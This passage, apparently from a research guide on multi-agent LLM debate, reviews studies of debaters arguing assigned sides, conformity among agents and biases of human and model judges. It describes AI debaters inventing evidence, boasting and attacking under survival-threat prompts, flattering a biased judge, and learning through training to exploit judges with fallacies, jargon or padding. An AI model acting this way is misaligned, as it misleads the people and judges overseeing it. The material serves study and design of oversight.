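The fourth result seems to contradict the third. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments that the same debater had written for opposite sides of a question. It was not told which argument matched the debater's stance. It tended to rate the argument against that stance as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). With 1,740 comparisons (three for each of four models on 145 questions), a preference as small as 55% to 45% would reach that level of significance. It also rated the argument that matched the debater's stance as less attacking about 54% of the time.

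Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with human liars, who often tell longer and more elaborate stories, but doubt that it applies to language models. The unpopular side of a moral question may also need more examples and explanation. Different models judged the debates and the individual arguments, which may explain part of the contradiction.

Together, the two results mean that good writing does not show that an argument is sincere. GPT-5-chat did not check whether the evidence was real, and debaters can invent evidence, as they did in the "debate hacking" Chen and colleagues observed. Training debaters on ratings of clarity and apparent support might therefore reward arguments that the debaters would reject. To detect performative argument, a reader has to check the claims and compare them with what the same agent writes for the other side.

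### Raising the stakes

Agents can also argue performatively without being assigned a side, if the prompt emphasizes winning enough. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told agents that they were in a zero-sum game with one winner and that the losing agent would "be removed from the platform". The prompt still named the task as their first priority. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) wrote proposals at the same time over several rounds, and each saw the others' earlier proposals.

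The tasks were hard search questions with known answers, open research questions and short persuasive essays. Another model scored each proposal for puffery (inflated claims about one's own work), incendiary tone, personal attacks and flattery. Ma and colleagues combined these into an "over-competition" score. They measured correctness by accuracy on the search questions and by factuality on the other tasks. Factuality was the average rating of the claims when checked against web searches.

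| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Search questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Research questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Research questions | Factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |
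| Persuasive essays | Factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The survival prompt raised over-competition on every task, and by far more on the two tasks without a single right answer. On the essays, puffery grew most, followed by incendiary tone and then personal attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted most, while Claude Opus 4 used the most inflammatory language. The essays drifted off topic in 80.7% of cases, up from 14.7%, but on the research questions drift fell from 25.4% to 17.5%.

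After each round, the fair judge, a separate model, scored the proposals for qualities such as correctness and clarity and gave advice that all the agents could read. It reduced over-competition on every task and restored some of the lost factuality, but accuracy on the search questions fell from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that the feedback made the agents converge and discouraged the guesses that a hard search requires. A designer who adds such a judge should measure correctness as well as tone. A biased judge, which praised some agents and criticized others regardless of what they wrote, made the agents flatter it more.

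The experiment tested the survival prompt as a whole, so it does not separate the effect of the threat of removal from that of the announcement that only one agent can win. Designers still have little reason to include such threats, because they give the agents no new information about the task and made the answers less reliable in these tests.

### Confidence during the debate

A debater that noticed its case failing could warn the judge by reporting lower confidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested whether debaters do this. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions. Each debate had assigned sides and three rounds of speeches, and after each speech the debater privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so if both debaters claim more than 50%, at least one is overconfident.

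On average, debaters gave themselves a 72.9% chance of winning after their opening speeches, before they had seen any opposing argument. The average rose to 83.3% after the final round. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at 75% or higher.

Differences in skill cannot explain this, because confidence also rose when models debated copies of themselves, from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen told the debaters that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence started at 50.0% but still rose to 57.1%. Telling them this did prevent the extreme cases in which both sides ended above 75%.

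The format may have contributed to the rise in confidence. Debaters stated their confidence after writing a speech but before seeing the opponent's speech from the same round, so each had seen one more speech from its own side. They apparently didn't allow for the missing reply, as a careful reasoner would. Prasad and Nguyen also compare the models with human college debaters in an earlier study, who gave themselves a 65% chance of winning on average, but whose estimates varied much more from one debate to another.

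These figures measure debaters' confidence that they will win, and a debater may expect to win with a position it considers false. Judges should give little weight to the confidence a debater expresses during a debate, whether in winning or in the truth of its position. The models in this experiment date from early 2025 or before, so a designer using newer models should repeat the measurements on them.

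### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Human groups have used assigned opposition for much longer. From 1587 the Catholic Church had an official, the devil's advocate, argue against each candidate for sainthood. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared people playing this role with people who really disagreed. She describes the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

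In the first experiment, begun in 1998, groups of four people, separated by partitions and communicating by computer, had to agree on compensation for an injured person. Everyone initially favored a low amount. In some groups, one member appeared to argue for a high amount. The experimenters had scripted these arguments, which were identical whether participants believed that this member sincerely disagreed or had been asked to play devil's advocate. When participants listed their thoughts afterwards, those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting their original position.

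Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a devil's advocate's true opinion matters. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, again with a scripted dissenter. Some groups did not know the devil's advocate's true opinion, some knew it was the opposite of the assigned position, and some knew it was the same. In other groups, the dissenter made the same arguments without being asked to. Only sincere dissent led participants to propose more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did not differ, so asking someone to play the role was enough to remove the benefit, even when everyone knew she believed her own arguments. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they cannot persuade that person.

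In her experiments, Nemeth kept the words the same and changed what listeners knew about the speaker. Carro and colleagues instead told the judge nothing about the debaters' stances, so any effect of belief had to come through the words. Human judges who know that a designer assigned the sides might discount both cases the way Nemeth's participants did, but her results can't show whether an AI judge would do the same. Her participants had also already taken a position, whereas the judge of a debate may start undecided. She measured how people thought and how many ideas they had, not whether they reached a correct answer.

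Assigned dissent sometimes helps people too. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) studied groups of three deciding how to divide money between two options. A devil's advocate made groups less likely to persist with a losing choice if the members had started with different preferences. This suggests choosing AI models that already disagree and then assigning them roles, though the effect may not carry over from people to AI agents.

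### Testing for performative argument

A designer can detect much performative argument by comparing what an agent says in its role with what it says outside that role. The central step is a side-swap test, in which the same agent argues both sides of a question. *Arguing for the Truth* swapped the roles of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in this way, so that each defended both right and wrong answers. A fuller test has four steps.

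1. Before assigning sides, ask each debater for its answer in a session that mentions no debate. Repeat and reword the question, and set aside any question on which the answer changes. Ask the judge as well. The timing matters with people, at least. *Self-Persuasion* found that competitors at two international debating competitions shifted their factual beliefs toward whichever side they had drawn at random.

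2. Hold each debate twice, exchanging the sides and keeping the models, prompts, length limits and speaking order the same.

3. Compare the two cases that each debater made. Record how often it won, how confident it was and how many of its checkable claims were true. Ignore polish, for the reasons given above.

4. Ask each debater for its own answer again, with the transcript available but before revealing the verdict. Ask for the answer only, since explanations of past behavior are unreliable. When Ma and colleagues asked o3 why it had competed too hard, it blamed the rules 7% of the time if told that it had won and 86% of the time if told that it had lost.

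This invented example shows how to read such a test. A debater gives stable answers to 80 questions about whether a function has a security flaw, and a team has already found the right answers by testing. Before the debate, the judge agrees with the debater on 60 questions and disagrees on 20.

| Invented results | Judge first agreed with debater (60) | Judge first disagreed (20) | All questions (80) |
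|---|---|---|---|
| Debater wins arguing its own answer | 50 (83%) | 6 (30%) | 56 (70%) |
| Debater wins arguing the opposite | 12 (20%) | 15 (75%) | 27 (34%) |

In the last column, the debater wins much more often when it argues from belief, but this seems to be mainly because of which side the judge favored at the start. That side usually won, whether or not the debater believed in it. When the debater had the judge's preferred side, it won 83% of the time if it believed in that side and 75% if it did not. When it had the other side, it won 30% of the time with belief and 20% without. Each comparison includes a group of only 20 questions, so both differences could easily be due to chance.

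Suppose also that the debater's average confidence was 81% when it argued for its own answer and 79% when it argued for the opposite, while the share of its checkable claims that were true fell from 88% to 61%. This is the clearest sign of performative argument in the invented data, because the debater made many more false claims for the assigned side but reported nearly the same confidence. The judge should not see the debater's confidence, and should rely on its claims only after checking them.

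Finally, suppose the debater kept its original answer on 78 questions after arguing for it, but on only 69 after arguing against it. Some of the 11 changes might be real corrections, because building the opposite case can reveal a flaw the agent had missed. The designer can check by comparing the new answers with the known ones. If four of the 11 are right and seven are wrong, arguing the assigned side led the debater to a wrong answer more often than to a right one. The designer should then use the answers from before the debate when counting the agents' independent opinions.

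## Telling persuasion from conformity when agents converge

An agent can also give up its answer because of what other agents write. Consensus-seeking debate depends on this. The agents revise their answers for a few rounds, and the most common answer then becomes the group's answer.

An agent that changes its answer may have been persuaded, may have conformed, or may have noticed its own mistake when the designer asked again. The cause does not determine whether the new answer is right, because a false argument can persuade an agent, and an agent that conforms to a correct majority ends up with the right answer.

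### Why agreement is weak evidence

Following a majority is sometimes sensible. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each agent is right 70% of the time. One agent answers A, then sees that three others answered B. If all four make their mistakes independently, A has about a 16% chance of being right, and the agent should switch. If the other three always make the same mistakes as each other, their answers are only as informative as one answer, and A still has a 50% chance. The agent can't tell which case it is in from those three answers alone.

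Copies of one model tend to share mistakes, and models from different companies may have picked up the same misconception from overlapping training data. Once agents read each other's messages, one agent's mistake can also become everyone's. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured this last effect with three copies of a model. They compared debate with "reflection", in which the agents get the same prompts for the same number of rounds but without the others' responses. For three voters, the number of effective independent voters is

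n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the agents' correctness. The result is 3 when their errors are independent and 1 when they are always right or wrong together. Batra and colleagues ran twelve rounds with each of three small models, on questions where the agents had first disagreed. The three debating agents ended up worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, while the reflecting agents were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

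In three-round debates, the majority's accuracy rose about 1.2 percentage points above the first vote for two models, and the third model's gain of 0.5 could be due to chance. All three agents also agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 points more often than under reflection, which matters to anyone who skips human review when the agents are unanimous. When a group began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time.

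### Right answers lost in debate

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* tested groups of three agents on common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA), exam questions from 57 fields (MMLU) and school maths problems (GSM8K). The groups covered every possible mixture of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and each debated for two rounds. On the common-sense questions, the majority vote was less accurate after debate in all ten groups, though some of the drops were small. The largest drop was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. Even a group with a majority of stronger agents, two Llama and one Mistral, did worse after debate on all three tests. Debate had better results on school maths, where six of the ten groups improved.

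Agents switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Conformity would produce this pattern, but so would reasonable doubt, because an agent that stands alone is more likely to be wrong. The experiment also had no condition in which agents reconsidered without reading each other's responses, so some might have abandoned their right answers anyway.

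In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) compared three conditions using teams of ten copies of a small model. The teams worked for three rounds on maths problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and on difficult multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Hard). In debate, each agent read its nine peers' answers and shortened reasoning. In self-correction, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own earlier answer. In the third condition, each agent read peers' reasoning about unrelated problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna call this "noise", but the messages were coherent and might have contained useful arithmetic, so the condition tests the effect of irrelevant messages rather than meaningless ones.

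| Test | Model | Debate | Unrelated messages | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

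Debate scored below self-correction in every row, though chance could explain the two Llama differences. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three pathways to failure.

In sycophantic conformity, agents adopt the most common answer among their peers. They did so up to 85.5% of the time, but this figure includes any cases where a good argument persuaded them.

Contextual fragility occurs when reading other agents' reasoning disrupts an agent's own. On GSM-Hard, Ministral agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time during debate. The team agreed less after debate than after self-correction, so the agents were not conforming to a majority. Unrelated messages alone lowered Ministral's score by 17 points, which suggests that the extra text caused much of the damage.

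Consensus collapse occurs when a group votes for a wrong answer even though at least one agent still has the right one. At least one of the ten Ministral agents was right on 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but the vote was right on only 20.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna call adoption of the most common answer the strongest predictor of the gap between these two rates. Their data fit that claim poorly, since the gap was largest where adoption was lowest (26.5%). The gap also overstates what a better vote could recover on multiple-choice questions, because when ten agents guess differently, one will often be right by luck.

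### Separating second thoughts, answers and reasons

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested each agent on the same question under three conditions. Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each agent answered again in three separate sessions, all starting from its first answer. In one session it saw nothing from its peers, in another it saw only their answers, and in the third it saw their answers and reasoning. This gave 5,200 cases, one per agent per question.

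Agents changed their answers in 37.0% of cases when they had no peer information. In the 3,277 cases where the agent kept its answer without peer information, it switched to a peer's answer 29.3% of the time after seeing peers' answers without their reasoning. Hao and colleagues call this strict conformity. In another 487 cases, the agent kept its answer after seeing only the peers' answers but adopted a peer's answer when it could also read the reasoning.

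| What preceded the change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Peers' answers | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Peers' answers and reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The last row gives little reason to assume that persuasion improves answers. These agents lost slightly more right answers than they gained, though they had already resisted two other chances to change and so are not a fair sample of agents reading arguments. The exchange did not improve the group's vote either. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote was right 77.35% of the time both when agents reconsidered alone and when they read each other's reasoning. The full exchange corrected 107 of the group's answers and spoiled another 107.

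The separation is imperfect because models are inconsistent. On another test, GPT-4o gave different answers to the same prompt in 22.4% of paired attempts. An agent that kept its answer when re-asked once might have changed it if re-asked again, so some of the measured conformity is probably chance. The wording of the re-ask also affects how often answers change. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told neutrally to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate also varies greatly between models, so a designer has to measure it on the model in use. On MMLU-Pro, with no peer present, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

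Batra and colleagues tested the parts of a peer's message separately on Qwen3.5-9B. The reasoning with the final answer removed shifted the agent's preference more than twice as far as the final answer alone. This is consistent with persuasion, but text can also influence an agent without being a good argument. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o a constructed wrong answer in 500 cases chosen because the model seemed susceptible. It adopted the answer 64.4% of the time when the answer came alone, 78.2% when it came with generic text that solved nothing, and 87.0% when it came with specific but false reasoning. The generic text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely to adopt the answer, but specific false reasoning swayed it too.

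Batra and colleagues also made agents answer right after reading their peers' responses, before writing any reasoning. Among the Qwen agents that changed their answers in debate, 65.4% already gave their new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed during reflection. A model can weigh an argument while reading it, so an early decision does not prove that the model ignored it. But a reviewer that writes "that settles my concern" may be explaining a choice it had already made.

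### What overall accuracy hides

Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, counted how often debate turned a right majority wrong, which they call a collapse, and a wrong majority right, which they call a correction. Three copies of the model GLM-4.6 answered 200 MMLU-Pro questions before and after debate. Debate overturned 6 of 152 right majorities and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones, so the majority's accuracy barely changed, from 76.0% to 75.5%.

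How often agents revise their answers doesn't show whether they move toward or away from the correct one. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on Llama 3.1 8B revised at almost the same rate, but the Llama groups lost 8.46% of their correct majorities, about four times as many as the Sonnet groups.

Many real tasks have no answer key. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading*, Huang, Alrassan and colleagues (2026) gave agents different investment theses, such as the view that the wider economy drives which industries do well. The agents, most of which ran on GPT-5 mini, proposed ways to divide money among stocks, criticized each other's proposals and revised their own. In debates with four agents and five rounds, the agents held 10% to 50% of the money in cash at the start and 55% to 61% at the end. Their portfolios converged most at the first revision, and strongly worded prompts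 against convergence did not prevent it.

Huang and colleagues call this sycophantic convergence, but their evidence does not establish the cause. They ran this version of the debate on only two market scenarios, and all the agents worked from the same market summary. The agents also settled on more cash than any of them had first proposed, so they were not simply copying a peer. Perhaps they chose cash because a cautious position is easy to defend against criticism. Asking the agents again without peer messages would have shown whether they would have moved toward cash anyway.

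### A procedure for measuring the effect of peers

A designer can separate these causes with a set of test questions that have known answers and resemble the real task.

Before the exchange, each agent answers privately and the designer saves the answer. Afterward, the designer counts changes from right to wrong, from wrong to right, and from one wrong answer to another. Two controls start from the same saved answers. In the first, the agent answers again with no peer message. Repeating this several times shows how often the agent changes its answer by chance. In the second, the agent sees its peers' answers without their reasons. The rest of the prompt and the number of rounds should stay the same.

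In this invented example, an agent answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. After the exchange, 8 right answers have become wrong and 10 wrong answers have become right. Accuracy rises only to 72%, although 18 answers changed. The gain is weak evidence that the exchange helped, because if each change were equally likely to go either way, at least 10 of the 18 would be corrections about 41% of the time.

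The agent had more chances to lose a right answer than to correct a wrong one. It lost 8 of 70 right answers (11%) and corrected 10 of 30 wrong ones (33%). To judge the 33%, the designer also needs to know how often a peer had the right answer. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, of the agents that were wrong and held firm when alone, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer.

Suppose the first control, with no peer message, turns 4 right answers wrong and 9 wrong answers right. Accuracy is then 75%, so the exchange did worse than reconsidering alone. We can sort the 18 changes by likely cause by comparing the same questions across all the conditions.

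| Invented results: changes after the full exchange | Right to wrong (8) | Wrong to right (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent made the same change with no peer message | 3 | 6 |
| Agent held firm alone, but made the change after seeing peers' answers | 4 | 1 |
| Agent made the change only after seeing peers' reasons | 1 | 3 |

Half of the changes did not depend on a peer. Seeing a peer's answer without its reasons accounts for five more, four of which did harm. Seeing the reasons accounts for the other four, three of which helped. If this pattern held over several hundred questions, the designer should try passing on the reasons while hiding which agent chose which answer. If reasons had done most of the harm, hiding the answers would not fix the problem.

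The middle row cannot distinguish conformity from collusion, because an agent that has learned to agree for reward would change its answer there too.

### Using different model families

Agents from different model families should make fewer identical mistakes, so their first answers are more useful together, but the agents can still abandon those answers during debate. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, debate lowered accuracy in 15 of 21 comparisons with mixed groups and in 6 of 9 with groups that used a single model.

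A team of agents can also improve by debating and still do worse than one of its members would alone. One GPT-4o mini agent and two Llama agents improved from 65.0% to 68.0% on MMLU by debating, but GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%. In Chen and colleagues' tests, mixing models helped when the two models were about equally good at finding errors.

Huang and colleagues found that mixing models from different providers did not prevent convergence in trading. In one scenario, three different assignments of models to roles produced identical portfolios. Each divided the money equally, which is an obvious default, so the models could have reached it without influencing each other.

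### Hiding the votes

A designer can let agents exchange reasons without showing which answer each one chose or how many chose it. Indirect evidence suggests this would prevent some conformity, since agents in the experiment by Hao and colleagues often switched after seeing answers without reasoning. But reasoning usually reveals the answer it supports, and Batra and colleagues found that reasoning influenced agents more than the answer did. Hiding the answers would therefore probably leave much of the influence in place.

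Removing descriptions of the agents may also help. Batra and colleagues found that all three of their models moved further toward a peer's answer when the prompt credited that peer with a strong track record instead of a poor one. Describing the peer as a professor had less effect. If the designer has not measured an agent's record, such a description influences the other agents without giving them any more evidence.

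### Stopping earlier

Fewer rounds give agents less time to converge, but Li and colleagues found that 58.9% of the 253 collapses they recorded in 6,925 debates began in the first round of discussion.

Cancelling the debate and keeping the first vote is worse. In 6,525 of the debates, this would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.48 points. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of debate, because keeping the first vote also stops agents from reconsidering alone, which might have produced some of those corrections. Li and colleagues also tried restoring the first vote only when the majority changed in the first round. On a separate set of debates with many collapses, this prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections. A rule like this improves accuracy only where collapses outnumber corrections.

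In private revision, agents reconsider their answers without reading each other's, and studies disagree on how well this works. Bertalanič and Fortuna found it as good as debate or better, with less than half as many tokens (the units of text that models process). Li and colleagues found it 1.44 to 4.81 points less accurate than debate across 12 settings when they counted ties as wrong. Much of that difference came from the ties. When they instead scored each tie as a random choice between the tied answers would score on average, the results ranged from 1.62 points worse than debate to 0.38 points better. Three agents that never talk can easily end with three different answers, whereas Bertalanič and Fortuna used ten agents and broke ties by stated confidence. A designer who chooses private revision therefore needs a good way to settle ties.

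### Controlling who hears whom

Having each agent read fewer peers' responses does little to reduce conformity. On GSM-Hard, Qwen agents adopted the most common answer 73.4% of the time when each read nine peers and 69.4% when each read two. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate did not beat self-correction, whether agents read two, four or nine peers.

Choosing which peers each agent reads, case by case, looks more promising. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller that compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning after each round, then decides which peers each agent will read and how much randomness to allow in its next response. With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 72.3% accuracy on four maths tests, compared with 65.3% for ordinary debate and 65.2% for a vote without debate. On four question-answering tests it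 averaged 73.7%, compared with 65.5% for ordinary debate and 68.2% for the vote. It used about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate. Accuracy fell when every agent read all the others, and also when no agent read any.

The controller needs training questions with known answers. Its higher accuracy does not prove that the agents conformed less, because the controller also changes how they write. It did better than filtering messages by the agents' own confidence, as CortexDebate does. CortexDebate averaged 63.5% on the maths tests, slightly below ordinary debate.

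### Telling agents to hold their ground

Instructions against conformity have mostly failed. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* told agents that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers, but the agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. In the trading study, gentle reminders to keep a distinct view had no measurable effect. A strict instruction to change no more than 10% of a portfolio raised the Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) of two agents by 0.14 over 35 scenarios. With a third agent, the gain shrank to 0.04, which could be chance.

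Even when an instruction makes agents conform less, it can block good changes of answer along with bad ones. Hao and colleagues prompted agents to think independently in the 20% of cases where they were most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful adoptions fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy. When the researchers used the answer key to prompt only agents that had started with the right answer, accuracy in a high-risk group rose by 14.6 points. A designer without an answer key needs another way to tell which agents should keep their answers, such as testing the claims they are arguing about.

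## Choosing a judge: how style and bias sway verdicts

A debater trained to win learns to use whatever persuades the judge, whether that is decisive evidence or just length, technical vocabulary or an invented source.

An opponent can limit judge exploitation only if the judge takes its objections into account, so a designer needs to know what sways the judge and by how much.

### Swaying human judges

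Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how much a debater's style of arguing sways people. They had language models debate who was responsible in four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers most often blamed. Each side gave an opening statement of facts, an argument and a rebuttal. The debaters could interpret facts from the story but not invent them.

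In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a party. One side correctly accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave dents in the thick carpet. The other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets.

Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. They used four manipulations:

- Anchoring: the speaker picks a fact from its opening statement and measures all later evidence against it.
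- Fallacies: the speaker relies on one of seven faulty forms of argument, such as misrepresenting the opponent's claim or pretending that only two explanations are possible.
- Jargon: the speaker describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- Verbosity: the speaker makes a longer case, with a second supporting reason.

For each story, the researchers applied each manipulation to the true side and to the false side, in two versions. Adding one plain debate per story brought the total to 68 debates. They recruited 400 people online. Each person judged one debate without reading the story and earned a small bonus for naming the culprit. The researchers excluded 31 people, mostly for reading implausibly fast, which left 369.

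| Manipulation | Shift toward the manipulated side (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The pooled shift across the four manipulations is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the shift for each one alone is not. Only 72 to 76 people judged each manipulation, and the differences between the four are well within what chance could produce.

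The average of 8.6 points combines unequal effects for the two speakers. People chose the first speaker in 70.8% of plain debates, 66.9% of debates where the first speaker used a manipulation, and 49.7% of debates where the second speaker did. Compared with plain debates, the manipulations helped the second speaker by 21 points and gave the first speaker no detectable help. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so chance may explain some of this difference, but a designer should not assume that a style helps both speakers equally.

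People also found the culprit more often when the true side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). Liu and colleagues interpret this as an advantage for the first speaker, the opposite of what Carro and colleagues saw with a model judge. But the true side spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two, so the difference could come from the stories, which varied greatly in difficulty.

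### An opponent who could not reply

Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches and left the other side's unchanged, so Fiona's accuser could never point out that the colonel's accuser had presented a guess about pockets as forensic analysis. The 2018 argument depends on an opponent being able to expose such things. The experiment therefore shows that a manner of arguing can sway people who read both sides of a case, but not that the effect persists when an opponent can answer. Nobody judged a one-sided version either, so the results do not show whether reading an opposing case made people easier or harder to sway.

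Liu and colleagues also screened the debates by showing each one to six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They kept a debate only if the manipulation moved at least one model toward the manipulated side and moved none away, and they regenerated the rest. The 8.6 points therefore come from manipulations that had already worked on at least one model, and unscreened ones might have less effect.

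The six models named the culprit in 54% of their verdicts on plain debates, in 78% when the true side used a manipulation, and in 28% when the false side did. These figures exaggerate the models' susceptibility because Liu and colleagues used the same verdicts to choose the debates, which selected for the models' weaknesses. The human figure does not have this problem, since they did not use people's verdicts to choose debates.

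Screening also makes the experiment more relevant to training in one respect, because training also selects for whatever persuades the judge. If styles selected on model judges also sway people, a debater trained against a model judge could become better at misleading human judges. Testing this would require people to judge unscreened debates too.

The verbosity manipulation, which had the largest estimated effect, is also flawed because it changes the evidence as well as the style. It adds a second relevant reason, supported by facts from the story, so a judge who found two reasons more convincing than one was not necessarily making a mistake. After one of these debates, a participant called the colonel's accuser more persuasive for highlighting the large pockets.

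After giving their verdicts, people answered questions about bias. The 30% who correctly identified which side had used a manipulation had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Noticing a manipulation may have helped them resist it, but people who had already rejected a side may also have been more inclined to call it biased. Of those who judged debates with no added manipulation, 49% still reported noticing biased behavior. Familiarity with the manipulation made no difference to whether people followed it. Those most confident in their verdicts were right less than half the time.

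### Why both sides would adopt the style

Suppose a judge finds the truth in 70% of debates when both sides argue plainly, and a certain style is worth 8.6 points to whichever side uses it. The judge's accuracy then depends on which side uses the style. The people in the experiment did worse than this hypothetical judge, naming the culprit in only about half of the plain debates.

| | Dishonest side argues plainly | Dishonest side uses the style |
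|---|---|---|
| Honest side argues plainly | 70.0% | 61.4% |
| Honest side uses the style | 78.6% | 70.0% |

The honest and dishonest sides each do better with the style whatever the other does, so both adopt it. The last cell assumes that their efforts cancel out, which Liu and colleagues did not test. If they do cancel out, the judge is as accurate as before but has to read more padding or jargon. Accuracy falls if the style helps the dishonest side more, which is plausible for fallacies, since a debater with good evidence needs them less.

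Training can turn a small advantage into a habit. Suppose a developer has copies of a model debate each other, keeps the winning speeches and trains the model to imitate them. If s is the share of speeches that use the style, each round of training changes it to s′, where

s′ / (1 − s′) = [s / (1 − s)] × (win rate with the style / win rate without it)

Averaged over right and wrong answers, a styled speech beats a plain one 58.6% of the time, and when both speeches are of the same kind, each wins half the time. A styled speech's win rate is therefore about 1.17 times a plain one's (58.6/50) while most opponents argue plainly, and about 1.21 times when most use the style. If one speech in ten uses the style at the start, more than nine in ten will use it after 26 rounds. The judge's weakness doesn't change over those rounds, but the debaters come to exploit it in nearly every debate. In real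 training, debaters would also try styles that no researcher had thought to test.

More persuasive debaters can make a judge more accurate, because persuasion can include choosing better evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges were more accurate when more persuasive models debated questions about stories that only the debaters could read. To see whether a debater is learning to choose better evidence or to exploit the judge, a designer can track the judge's accuracy on questions with known answers as the debater trains. If the debater beats its earlier versions more often while the judge's accuracy stays level or falls, it is probably learning to exploit the judge.

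### The biases of model judges

Training a debater takes far more verdicts than people can supply, so the judge is usually another model. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges were more accurate than model judges in every setup. Newer models may have closed this gap, but they have biases of their own.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers that an unbiased judge should call a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with a certain feature minus the share for the answer without it, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the answer with the feature always wins. The strongest bias was for formatting. When one answer used headings, bullet points and bold type and the other gave the same content in plain prose, scores ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared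 30 of these pairs preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while the four most biased models preferred it 73% to 97% of the time.

Length affected different models differently. Llama 3.3 70B preferred answers padded to nearly three times their original length (0.44), while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter ones (−0.12). A debater trained against Llama would learn to pad its answers, and one trained against Claude might learn to be brief. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that judges that work with images as well as text were more susceptible to length than to the order of the answers.

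Studies seem to disagree on whether order still matters, but their results can both be true. A judge that switches toward the first answer as often as toward the second has no average preference for either position, even though its verdicts depend on the order. Soumik tested for an effect of order with pairs of identical answers and found scores of at most 0.04. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared different answers in both orders and found that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same verdict both times on only 87.4% of pairs and gpt-oss-120b on 80.0%.

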